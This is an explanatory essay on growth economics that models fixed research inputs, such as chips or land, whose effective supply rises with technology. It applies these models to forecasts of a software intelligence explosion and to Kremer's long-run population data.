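# Research inputs in fixed supply whose effective supply grows with technology, and what they imply for growth forecasts

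## What does it mean for a fixed research input to grow in effect?

Economists who study growth treat better technology as the product of research, which takes labour, equipment and time. Some of these inputs can multiply quickly, but others cannot within the period a forecaster cares about. A company may wait years for more computer chips, and no university can train a new generation of experts in a month. But better technology can get more work out of an input even when its quantity stays the same.

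Suppose an AI laboratory owns 10,000 chips, enough to run 100 experiments of a certain kind each month. Its researchers then find an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computation. The laboratory still owns 10,000 chips, but it can now run 200 of those experiments a month, which would have taken 20,000 chips before. Some of the extra experiments may lead to even better algorithms, which would let the same chips do still more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) describes a stronger version of this loop, in which the chips run automated researchers and each improvement lets the laboratory run more of them. Whether such a loop accelerates or dies out depends partly on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

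### The idea production function

Growth theorists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that links the pace of progress to the effort that goes in. A common form is:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the technology level, an index of how good a technology is. For computer chips the index might be the number of transistors on a chip, and for corn the yield per acre. For a whole economy, economists usually use total factor productivity, which measures how much output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A increases per unit of time. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers or the number of experiments they run. The constant δ (delta) sets the scale.

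The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to parallel effort. It is the percentage rise in the pace of progress when simultaneous research effort rises by 1%. Doubling the pace takes twice the effort if λ is 1 and four times the effort if λ is 0.5.

The role of β (beta), the difficulty of new ideas, is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the pace of progress into a percentage growth rate:

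(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With constant research effort and a β of 1, the growth rate halves each time the technology level doubles. With a β of 0.2 it falls by about 13% per doubling, and with a β of zero it stays constant.

"Harder" therefore refers to percentage growth, which causes a good deal of confusion. Matt Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, uses American corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 to roughly 150, so the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Some writers don't see this as growing difficulty, but in the equation above it corresponds to a β of 1.

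At any other value of β, past discoveries change how productive researchers are. Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes φ for the exponent 1−β. When φ is positive, past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. When φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, as in fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The growth rate can fall in either case. If β lies between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to the index per year than a predecessor did, but the index has grown faster than those additions, so the percentage gain still shrinks.

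### Why a second team may add little

λ usually lies below 1, and the reason goes back to a peculiarity of ideas. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. A chip is rival, and so is an hour of an engineer's time. A design is nonrival: any number of factories can use it at once. Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrates this with a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a new disk drive and then makes the drive in one factory with 100 workers. To double its output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers. It does not have to design the drive again.

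This property makes ideas valuable but also makes repeated research nearly worthless. A manufacturer with twice the inputs can always do the same thing twice, but as Trammell points out, two research teams that do the same work end up with two copies of one blueprint. Extra research effort speeds progress only as far as people can split a problem into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

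### Effective supply

A fixed input is something research needs whose quantity cannot grow over the period of the forecast. Its effective supply is the work it can do at the current technology level. Writing F for the quantity, effective supply is

F × A^η

where η (eta), the effective-supply elasticity, is the percentage rise in effective supply when the technology level rises by 1%. In the laboratory with 10,000 chips, if A measures the efficiency of the algorithms, η is 1, since twice the efficiency means twice the experiments. An η of 0.5 would mean that doubling the technology level adds about 41% to the work the input can do. An η of zero describes an input that better technology does not stretch at all, such as a growing season in a field trial that has to run for a full season.

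Growth in the effect of a fixed input differs from two other ways a shortage can ease. The laboratory could buy more chips, but then F itself rises and the input was never fixed. Or its researchers could find a mathematical argument that settles a question that used to take a hundred experiments. The chips then do no more work than before, but the project needs less of that work. The difference affects what limits progress afterwards. An algorithm that halves the computation each experiment needs makes each chip more useful, but a method that replaces experiments with argument makes the project depend more on the people who can make the argument, and they may be just as scarce.

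When the fixed input supplies all the research effort, R equals F × A^η and the idea production function becomes:

dA/dt = δ F^λ A^(1−β+λη)

The technology level now affects the growth rate in two opposing ways. A higher A makes the next percentage gain harder to find, through β, and increases the effective supply of the fixed input, through λη. Someone who observed only the quantity F and the progress of A could estimate the net difficulty, β − λη, but not the two effects separately. An estimate of β therefore depends on how research effort is counted. If a study counts researchers by the head, its estimate of β already includes the help they get from better instruments, and a forecaster who adds that help again through η counts it twice.

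### A fixed stock of skill in growth theory

The thought that a fixed input could sustain growth has a respectable history in economics, and Romer's article is its best-known statement. In that model the population has a fixed stock of human capital, meaning skills from schooling and training. Romer fixed it largely for technical reasons, though also with an argument: people live for a limited time, so the years of education in a population of constant size cannot grow forever. Designs outlive their inventors and can accumulate without bound. The equation for new designs is

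dA/dt = δ H_A A

where H_A is the human capital employed in research. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate equals δ H_A, which stays constant as long as the same amount of skill goes into research.

Romer's explanation is very close to the idea of effective supply. He argues that a college-educated engineer today has the same human capital as one a hundred years earlier, but achieves more because of the knowledge accumulated in between. In our notation, the stock of skill is F, λ is 1, and the engineer's effective supply grows in proportion to knowledge, so η is 1. Growth then stays constant if β is also 1, because the growth in effective supply exactly offsets the growing difficulty. Setting both η and β to zero gives the same equation.

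Unbounded growth in Romer's model depends on knowledge raising researchers' productivity in exact proportion, and Romer wrote that such growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If knowledge raised their productivity less than proportionally, skilled people would shift from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. Romer chose the proportional form because it was convenient and because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

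If a country's growth rate is proportional to the amount of research it does, doubling its researchers should double its growth rate. Economists call this prediction a scale effect. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) found evidence against it in the record of industrialised economies. Populations grew greatly over the twentieth century, and the share of people doing research grew even faster, but growth rates did not rise.

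Jones kept Romer's framework but dropped the exact balance, so that the net difficulty is positive. The consequence takes one step to derive. Count research effort in people, so that β already includes whatever help they get from better tools. For the growth rate δ R^λ A^(−β) to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which requires

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) / β

If λ is 1, β is 2 and the research workforce grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the economy produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends mainly on the growth of the population from which researchers come, which most models take as given.

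Romer and Jones thus disagree about how much knowledge helps researchers. It fully offsets the rising difficulty of research in Romer's model, but only partly in Jones's. A fixed input whose effective supply rises fast enough could sustain growth as a growing workforce does in Jones's model, and could even push growth above Romer's constant rate.

### How much harder ideas have become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known measurement of this difficulty. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period studied as in the early 1970s.

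The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the "effective number of researchers" behind it. "Effective" has its own meaning there. The number is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. For Moore's law, growth held at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on whose spending one counts. A narrow count, which weights each firm's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives a factor of 8, and a broader one gives 26. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

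The same working paper turns these trends into values of β, on the assumption that λ is 1:

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (total factor productivity) | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, two measures of research | 1969–2009 | −9.9% and −6.2% | 7.2 and 4.5 |
| Sales of US listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

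Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors than in the economy as a whole, but β is far smaller for semiconductors because transistor counts doubled many times over the period and research productivity fell only slightly with each doubling. For the whole economy, a β of 3.4 means that doubling the economy's productivity would cut the growth rate from a constant research effort to about a tenth of its previous level. Part of the contrast arises because β depends on the index used to measure progress. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, an index of usefulness would give a β twice as large for the same research.

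The value assumed for λ affects the size of these results more than their direction. Bloom and colleagues note that economists have not agreed on a value, and they repeat their main calculations with λ at 3/4. A lower λ means that the extra researchers contributed less, so a smaller rise in difficulty is enough to explain the results. Research productivity still falls even if the growth of research effort is cut in half, an adjustment they call extreme.

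The decline itself is less disputed than what it means. Clancy finds that, on many measures and with few exceptions, constant proportional progress takes ever more research, but adds that the cause could as easily be research institutions as nature. Another school of growth theory holds that a larger population spreads its researchers over more products, so effort per product need not rise. The case studies of single technologies were meant to test that view. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, thinks they did not settle the matter, because entrepreneurs may abandon a product once it becomes hard to improve and start on a new one. Trammell guesses that growing difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long slowdown in progress per unit of research.

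*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer challenge, using four decades of data on American firms. It finds that patents per unit of research input have been rising, and that the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, suggests several possible causes outside research, including a slower spread of ideas between firms and slower growth of the labour supply since the 1970s. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, but their steady link to productivity makes it harder to dismiss the finding as the result of more trivial patents. If the finding holds up, estimates of β based on sales or national productivity are too high, because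 they attribute to research a slowdown that arises elsewhere. The estimate for Moore's law is less affected because it is based on a count of transistors.

### When knowledge shrinks an input

η need not be positive. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, observes that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. As the frontier moves out, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for invention, or specialise, which means each can do less alone. Jones's example of specialisation is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, so they depended on Federico Faggin.

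Patent records show both responses. Between 1975 and 1999 the average number of inventors on a US patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and Jones found the increase in all 36 technological categories. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The age figures are weaker evidence because they come from a public website that supplied birth dates for about a quarter of the inventors searched, and those inventors were not a random sample. The lost time is also modest, since 0.66 years is less than 2% of a forty-year career. Specialisation has a further effect that is harder to measure, because a team of three narrow experts may be worth more or less than three broad ones.

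In Jones's growth model, the burden of knowledge has much the same effect as using up the easy ideas. A negative η in the two-channel equation raises the net difficulty, β − λη, so in a study that counts researchers by headcount, the burden will look like ideas getting harder to find. Some of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured may therefore be a decline in experts' effective time.

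Accumulated knowledge gives experts better tools but also lengthens their training. Romer's engineer illustrates the first effect and Benjamin Jones's inventor the second, and only measurement can establish which is larger in a given field. Chips don't have this drawback, since a laboratory can load a better algorithm onto all of them at once. Automated researchers might also avoid most of it. New copies of an AI system can begin with identical knowledge, as Trammell notes, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education.

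## When does growth on a fixed input speed up, hold steady or slow down?

Better technology gets more work out of a fixed input, but it also leaves harder problems to solve. Whether growth speeds up depends on which effect is stronger, and one exponent is enough to compare them. Take the equation for an input that supplies all the research effort, and divide both sides by A:

(dA/dt)/A = δ F^λ A^k, where k = λη − β

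This k is the net difficulty with its sign reversed. F is constant, so the growth rate is proportional to A^k.

### Three regimes

If k is above zero, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. At a k of 0.2, for example, it rises by about 15% each time A doubles. If k is zero, the growth rate stays at δ F^λ. If k is below zero, the growth rate falls as the technology improves, but the technology never stops improving.

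Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same three cases in a more general model whose exponents may change over time. They use the percentage by which the pace of progress, dA/dt, rises when A rises by 1% and nothing outside the loop changes. In the equation above, this is 1 + k. If it is below 1, growth fizzles out. They call a value of exactly 1 a knife-edge, because the slightest change in any exponent makes growth either speed up or fizzle out.

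Much of the AI literature states the test in terms of the returns to research, r = λη/β. The two versions agree because k = β(r − 1), so for positive β, k is above zero exactly when r is above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains r intuitively. If research effort has been growing steadily, each doubling of effort brings λ/β doublings of the technology level, and therefore λη/β doublings of the work a fixed input can do. When r is 1.5, doubling the effort yields one and a half doublings of effective supply, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. When r is 0.7, it yields only part of what the next doubling needs, so growth slows.

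r is also easier to compare between studies, because the technology level has no natural units. Switching to another index rescales β, η and k in the same proportion, so r stays the same. To work out how fast growth changes, though, one needs k.

### How the paths unfold

Write g for the growth rate and g0 for its value at the start. Since g is proportional to A^k, and A grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate k × g. It follows that 1/g, which is a length of time, shrinks by k years every year:

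1/g = 1/g0 − kt

Turning this upside down gives the growth rate at any date, g0/(1 − k g0 t). Adding up growth at that rate from the start gives the technology level:

A(t) = A0 (1 − k g0 t)^(−1/k)

As k approaches zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth, A0 e^(g0 t). If k is positive, the expression in brackets reaches zero at

t = 1/(k g0)

and A passes every finite level before that date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, or a blow-up.

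As an example, take a technology with λ at 0.5 and η at 1 that starts out growing at 0.5 a year, or 50% with continuous compounding. Only β differs between the columns:

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| r | 1.67 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Technology level after 1 year (start = 1) | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| After 5 years | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| After 9 years | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
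| Yearly growth rate after 9 years | 500% | 50% | 26% |
| Blow-up | after 10 years | never | never |

At a β of 0.3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. The first takes 1.3 years, the second takes 1.1, and the infinite series of doublings takes exactly ten years in total.

Slowing growth can take many forms. Groth, Koch and Steger (2024), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, complain that growth theory usually offers a choice between exponential growth and stagnation, despite the continuous range of paths between them. At a β of 0.7, the technology level eventually rises with the fifth power of time, which is still fast enough to multiply it by 32 in ten years. At a k of −1, it rises along a straight line, as American corn yields did. Growth at much lower values of k is hard to tell from stagnation. For the US economy, the published version of Bloom and colleagues'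 article puts β at 3.1, compared with 3.4 in the working paper, and this estimate includes the help researchers get from better tools. At that value, a constant research workforce that raises productivity by 1% a year today would need about 240 years to double it and about 2,100 more to double it again.

The paths in this example are hard to tell apart early on. After one year the highest and lowest differ by only 5%, which is less than the measurement error in most indices of technology. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how long an observer would need to identify the regime. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and arrive more often as technology advances if k is positive. This randomness doesn't move the boundary between the regimes, but it makes the regime harder to recognise. If each improvement raises A by 10%, and the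 observer already knows the initial rate of improvements and that k is either zero or 0.2, their formula gives about 45 improvements to determine which value is right with a 5% chance of error. If k is 0.2, technology has by then grown about 70-fold and is more than halfway to its blow-up date. Real observers would need longer because they know much less at the start.

### What a blow-up date means

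Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes a technology will reach infinity. The model must stop applying before the blow-up date, because something the equation leaves out will by then determine growth.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, as Li and colleagues recount. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but it stopped fitting the data decades before that date, since the growth rate of the world's population peaked around 1970. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted newer data and obtained a date around 2052, which they treated as the sign of a change of regime that might already have begun. That reading is sensible, but it makes the date difficult to test, because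 a slowdown eighty years earlier counts as a success.

The equation leaves out the time it takes to put an improvement to use. In the equation, an improvement adds to research effort as soon as it is discovered. In practice, someone has to build the better tool or train the better model before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a blow-up is possible. If every trip takes at least a week, only a finite number of trips fits into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the individual gains become.

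Growth can still be faster than any exponential when the loop has a fixed delay. Li and colleagues find that if r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually multiplies by r over each delay. At an r of 1.67, the number of digits in A would grow by two thirds each time. With a minimum generation time, A therefore no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but growth still accelerates, and comparing r with 1 still shows whether it will.

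The model can still be useful before it eventually fails. Ord points out that a curve of this kind may fit for only a short time and yet cover an enormous range of technology levels. In the example, technology improves 32-fold in the first five years and a further 3,000-fold in the next four. If the model held for nine of the ten years, it would cover a roughly 100,000-fold improvement.

The blow-up date is hard to forecast well, however, because the wait until it is inversely proportional to k. Suppose growth starts at 50% a year and k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The median wait is then ten years, but there is a 5% chance that the wait is more than a century. The average wait is infinite, because values of k just above zero give extremely long waits. Li and colleagues prove that the average is infinite whenever values of k close to zero are possible in this way. A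 forecaster who reports a date should give the median and a range.

The predicted time to blow-up depends on how the initial growth rate is defined. Li and colleagues illustrate the formula with a k of 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The blow-up comes after 16.65 months if growth starts at the rate that would double A every 4.5 months, but after 19 months if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, with growth accelerating along the way.

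### Larger stocks and growing stocks

The quantity of the fixed input affects the path only through the initial growth rate, δ F^λ A0^k. With λ at 0.5, doubling the stock raises that rate by 41%, so every path runs 1.41 times as fast. At a β of 0.3, the blow-up comes after 7.1 years instead of ten. At a β of 0.7, the technology level after five years is 14 instead of 8. That is higher than the steady path reached with the smaller stock, but the growth rate still falls from the beginning. A laboratory with a huge stock of chips may thus be far ahead of its rivals even as its growth slows.

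Now let the stock grow at a constant rate x. The input is then no longer fixed, but this case matters because most of the stocks that people worry about, including chips, do grow. The growth rate g now changes for two reasons:

growth rate of g = λx + kg

If k is negative, the two terms have opposite signs. A high g falls and a low g rises, until g settles where the terms cancel:

g = λx/(β − λη)

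At a β of 0.7, if the stock grows by 20% a year, technology keeps growing at its starting rate of 50% instead of slowing. If technology did not stretch the input at all (η = 0), the same growing stock would sustain growth of only 14%. Stretching therefore multiplies the contribution of a growing stock by 1/(1 − r), here 3.5, and this multiplier becomes very large as r approaches 1.

If k is positive, both terms raise the growth rate, and the path blows up sooner. With the same 20% growth in the stock, the path with a β of 0.3 blows up after 6.9 years instead of ten.

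These results help with a dispute about whether growth in computing power makes a software intelligence explosion likelier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls the fixed-stock model conservative because computing power will probably grow. Some forecasters go further and conclude that this growth makes an explosion likelier than the fixed-stock analysis suggests. Critics reply that it does not change the likelihood. Effective compute is the stock of chips multiplied by software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. An exponentially growing stock adds a constant to that sum, which cannot make it rise over time.

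The critics are right for almost every value of r. If r is below 1, a growing stock sustains progress, but the rate of progress levels off. If r is above 1, the explosion would happen even with a fixed stock. DeepMind's remark is correct if it is about speed, and growing stocks may well allow AI to do the research sooner, but neither point is relevant to whether r is above 1.

The critics treat the growth of software efficiency as independent of the stock, but a larger stock also means more software research. When r is exactly 1 and k is zero, a fixed stock gives steady exponential growth. If the stock grows at all, technology's growth rate itself grows at λx indefinitely. In the example, with the stock growing by 20% a year, that rate doubles about every seven years. Growth accelerates, though there is no blow-up date. Whether this counts as a software intelligence explosion depends on the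 definition, since better software alone would not have caused the acceleration.

An r of exactly 1 is very unlikely, but values just below it behave similarly for a long time. For example, a β of 0.51 gives an r of 0.98. If the stock grows by 20% a year, the growth rate then climbs from 50% towards a ceiling of 1,000%, and takes about thirty years to get halfway. During those decades, a forecaster would see what looked like an explosion and could reasonably plan as if it were one.

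All this assumes that the stock grows at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. But if better AI earns profits that pay for more chips, technology also affects how fast the stock grows. Cunningham and colleagues show that this kind of economic feedback adds to the feedback from software, so the whole system can accelerate even when software alone would not.

### What a constant input can and cannot show

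Estimating k requires growth rates at several technology levels. If the growth rate rose by 15% while A doubled and the input stayed constant, k is about 0.2. A single growth rate is not enough. Kendiukhov (2020) argues similarly in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that, when human engineers improve AI, steady exponential growth is compatible with any relationship between an AI system's ability and its skill at improving AI, because one can always choose a constant that reproduces the current rate.

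Even with a long record, an observer cannot tell why k has the value it does. Suppose k is −0.2. New ideas may be hard to find, with a β of 0.7, while better technology stretches the input in full proportion. Or technology may not stretch the input at all, while old ideas help researchers find new ones so much that β is only 0.2. Both explanations imply the same path, even if the stock changes, because η and β affect every formula above only through k. Cunningham and colleagues draw the two effects as separate loops, one running directly from existing algorithms to new ones and the other through more capable AI systems, and add them together to find the regime.

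The distinction matters when research shifts from people to chips, because the forecaster must then add a stretching effect to an old estimate of difficulty without counting that effect twice. The two effects may also change at different rates, as they do near a physical limit.

One way to separate them is to measure effective supply directly, for example by counting how many standard experiments the same chips can run each year. Another is to study a period when research effort grew for outside reasons, such as hiring. Tadepalli shows that if effort and technology both grew steadily, r equals the growth rate of the input's efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency rose by 30% a year while effort rose by 20%, r would be 1.5.

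This ratio depends on conditions that may not hold. In AI, the stock of chips grew while software improved. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that some of the progress credited to software may have depended on the extra computing power, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock. The ratio also comes from a period with far less research effort than a fully automated laboratory would have. Trammell argues that if only a limited amount of effort is useful at any one time, a ratio above 1 no longer determines whether growth speeds up. The test also assumes that the stretched input can do all the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that the test fails if research also needs an input that the loop cannot multiply.

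### Approaching a physical limit

Every input has a limit to the work it can do. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% of the hardware's capacity, programmers can at most double its speed. In the model, such a limit means that η falls towards zero. The technology level may still rise, but it adds less and less to the work the input can do. Chan and colleagues conclude that r must eventually drop below 1. If the limit applies to the technology as well, β rises too and r falls sooner.

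Growth stops accelerating when η falls to β/λ, which is 0.6 at a β of 0.3, well before η reaches zero. Suppose the work done by each unit of input rises in proportion to A at first but can never exceed about 1,000 times its starting level, following A/(1 + A/1,000). After seven and a half years, growth peaks at about 140% a year, with effective supply at 40% of its ceiling, and then slows. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

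Early growth gives almost no information about how high the ceiling is. After five years, the growth rate in this example is only about 2% lower than it would be without any limit. But the ceiling has a large effect on how fast growth eventually gets. If it were a thousand times higher, technology's growth rate would peak less than two years later, at nearly 570% a year.

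## Has an economy ever grown this way?

The longest test comes from the world economy before industrialisation. Most people lived off the land. Its area hardly changed, but better crops and tools let it feed more people. If more people also had more ideas, each improvement would have helped bring about the next. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) turns this argument into a model and compares the model with population estimates going back a million years.

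### From land to people to ideas

Output in Kremer's model depends on the technology level A, the population p and the amount of land T:

Y = A p^a T^(1−a)

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and 1−a is the share of output that goes to landowners. Dividing by p gives income per person, A (T/p)^(1−a), which falls as more people crowd onto the same land. Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus: the population grows when income is above a subsistence level, s, and shrinks when income is below it. Population therefore settles where income equals s, which gives

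p = T (A/s)^(1/(1−a))

This has the form F × A^η, with land as the fixed input and η equal to 1/(1−a). If the land share is one third, η is 3, and doubling the technology level multiplies the population by eight. Kremer considers one third a high estimate, since landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and people did some work outside farming even in very poor economies. A smaller share makes the effect stronger, because crowding then reduces each person's output less. At a share of one quarter, doubling the technology level would multiply the population by sixteen.

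Land feeds the people who do research. Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something is the same regardless of population size. Charles Jones traces this idea to William Petty, who argued in 1682 that an ingenious person is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use what one person invents, so technology grows at the rate δp, where p is the population and δ is each person's contribution to the growth rate. Population grows η times as fast as technology. If η is 3, population grows at the rate 3δp, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

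This simple version sets λ at 1 and β at 0. With other values, the growth rate of population is proportional to p^B, where

B = λ − β/η

B is above zero exactly when r = λη/β is above 1, the condition for accelerating growth. If each invention adds a constant amount to the technology level, so that β is 1, B falls only to two thirds. When technology raises the effective supply of land this easily, growth can therefore keep accelerating even if ideas become harder to find.

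### Population growth against population

If B is 1, dividing the growth rate of population by its level should always give about the same number. Kremer's data cover 37 periods, of which these are a selection:

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 |
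| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7 |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | −0.1 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4 |

The last column stays fairly level from the year 1000 on, except in the century of the Black Death. Across all 37 periods, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, with a standard error of 0.03. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, the figure would have been zero. When Kremer estimated B instead of assuming it, he got 1.03 from the full record and between 0.9 and 1.4 from other samples and weightings.

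Random errors in the data would tend to hide this pattern, because an underestimate of population makes the growth that follows look too fast. But growth rates changed far more in the last few centuries than in all the millennia before, so a close fit over the whole record is weak evidence about the early part. Kremer's long averages are better evidence for that part. Population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600.

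### Regions that the sea separated

Comparing countries is a poor test of whether more people produce more technology, because inventions cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies from all over the world. The end of the last ice age created a better comparison. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions and almost ended contact between them for more than eleven thousand years.

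If these regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest. By 1500 the ranking of their technology matched the ranking of their land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmania came fourth. Its people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four surviving regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24.

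Kremer also predicted population densities, choosing the productivity of research so that the model matched the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model explains why the two smallest populations hardly grew denser in eleven thousand years, but its prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low. It also requires population to have an effect on growth about six times as strong as in the worldwide data. Kremer suggests that the starting population may have been larger than estimated, and that sub-Saharan Africa should perhaps count as a separate region because it had little contact across the Sahara. With both changes, the prediction for the Americas rises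 to about 0.2.

The ranking is more persuasive than the densities, but it covers only four cases. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, repeated the long-run test with better statistics and with world output in place of population. Kremer's method added random errors to a smooth path. In Roodman's model, chance events alter the path itself, so that a plague or an early invention affects everything that comes later. Roughly,

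growth rate of Y = s Y^B − d + random shocks

where s here measures how strongly output feeds back into growth and d is depreciation. On data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the world economy raises the first term by about 46%. Most of the historical record lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths that the fitted model generates. Projected forward, the median path becomes infinite in 2047.

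The model fits worse when it is used to predict history step by step. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the work, reports that when the model uses only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile of predictions from earlier data, while every observation since 1990 is unusually low. Industrialisation was faster, and recent growth slower, than a single smooth law implies.

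Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the early data cannot support such a law. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Later datasets provide little independent support. Kremer took most of his estimates from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for *What We Owe the Future*. Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500, and Roodman uses both the atlas and Maddison's estimates. Roodman also had to fill gaps in output before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population, so his series shows income falling after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe.

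Changing even one of these population estimates can greatly alter the growth rates. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1, 50% more than in Kremer's table, average growth would have been 0.042% a year before that date and 0.047% from then until 1600, so the acceleration between the two periods would almost vanish. An error of that size is quite possible, because the climate database from which Roodman takes error ranges gives plus or minus 75% for that year. Roodman checked the effect of errors by raising or lowering all the early figures together, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But this check leaves out errors that affect one date more than the next, which matter most for growth rates.

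When Garfinkel fitted Kremer's equation to only the population data up to 1700, B came out between −0.2 and 0.5. A B of zero would mean ordinary exponential growth, so these data cannot establish that growth was accelerating before industrialisation. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had put too much weight on whether B equals 1, since any value above zero produces acceleration. That is right, but Garfinkel's range also includes zero.

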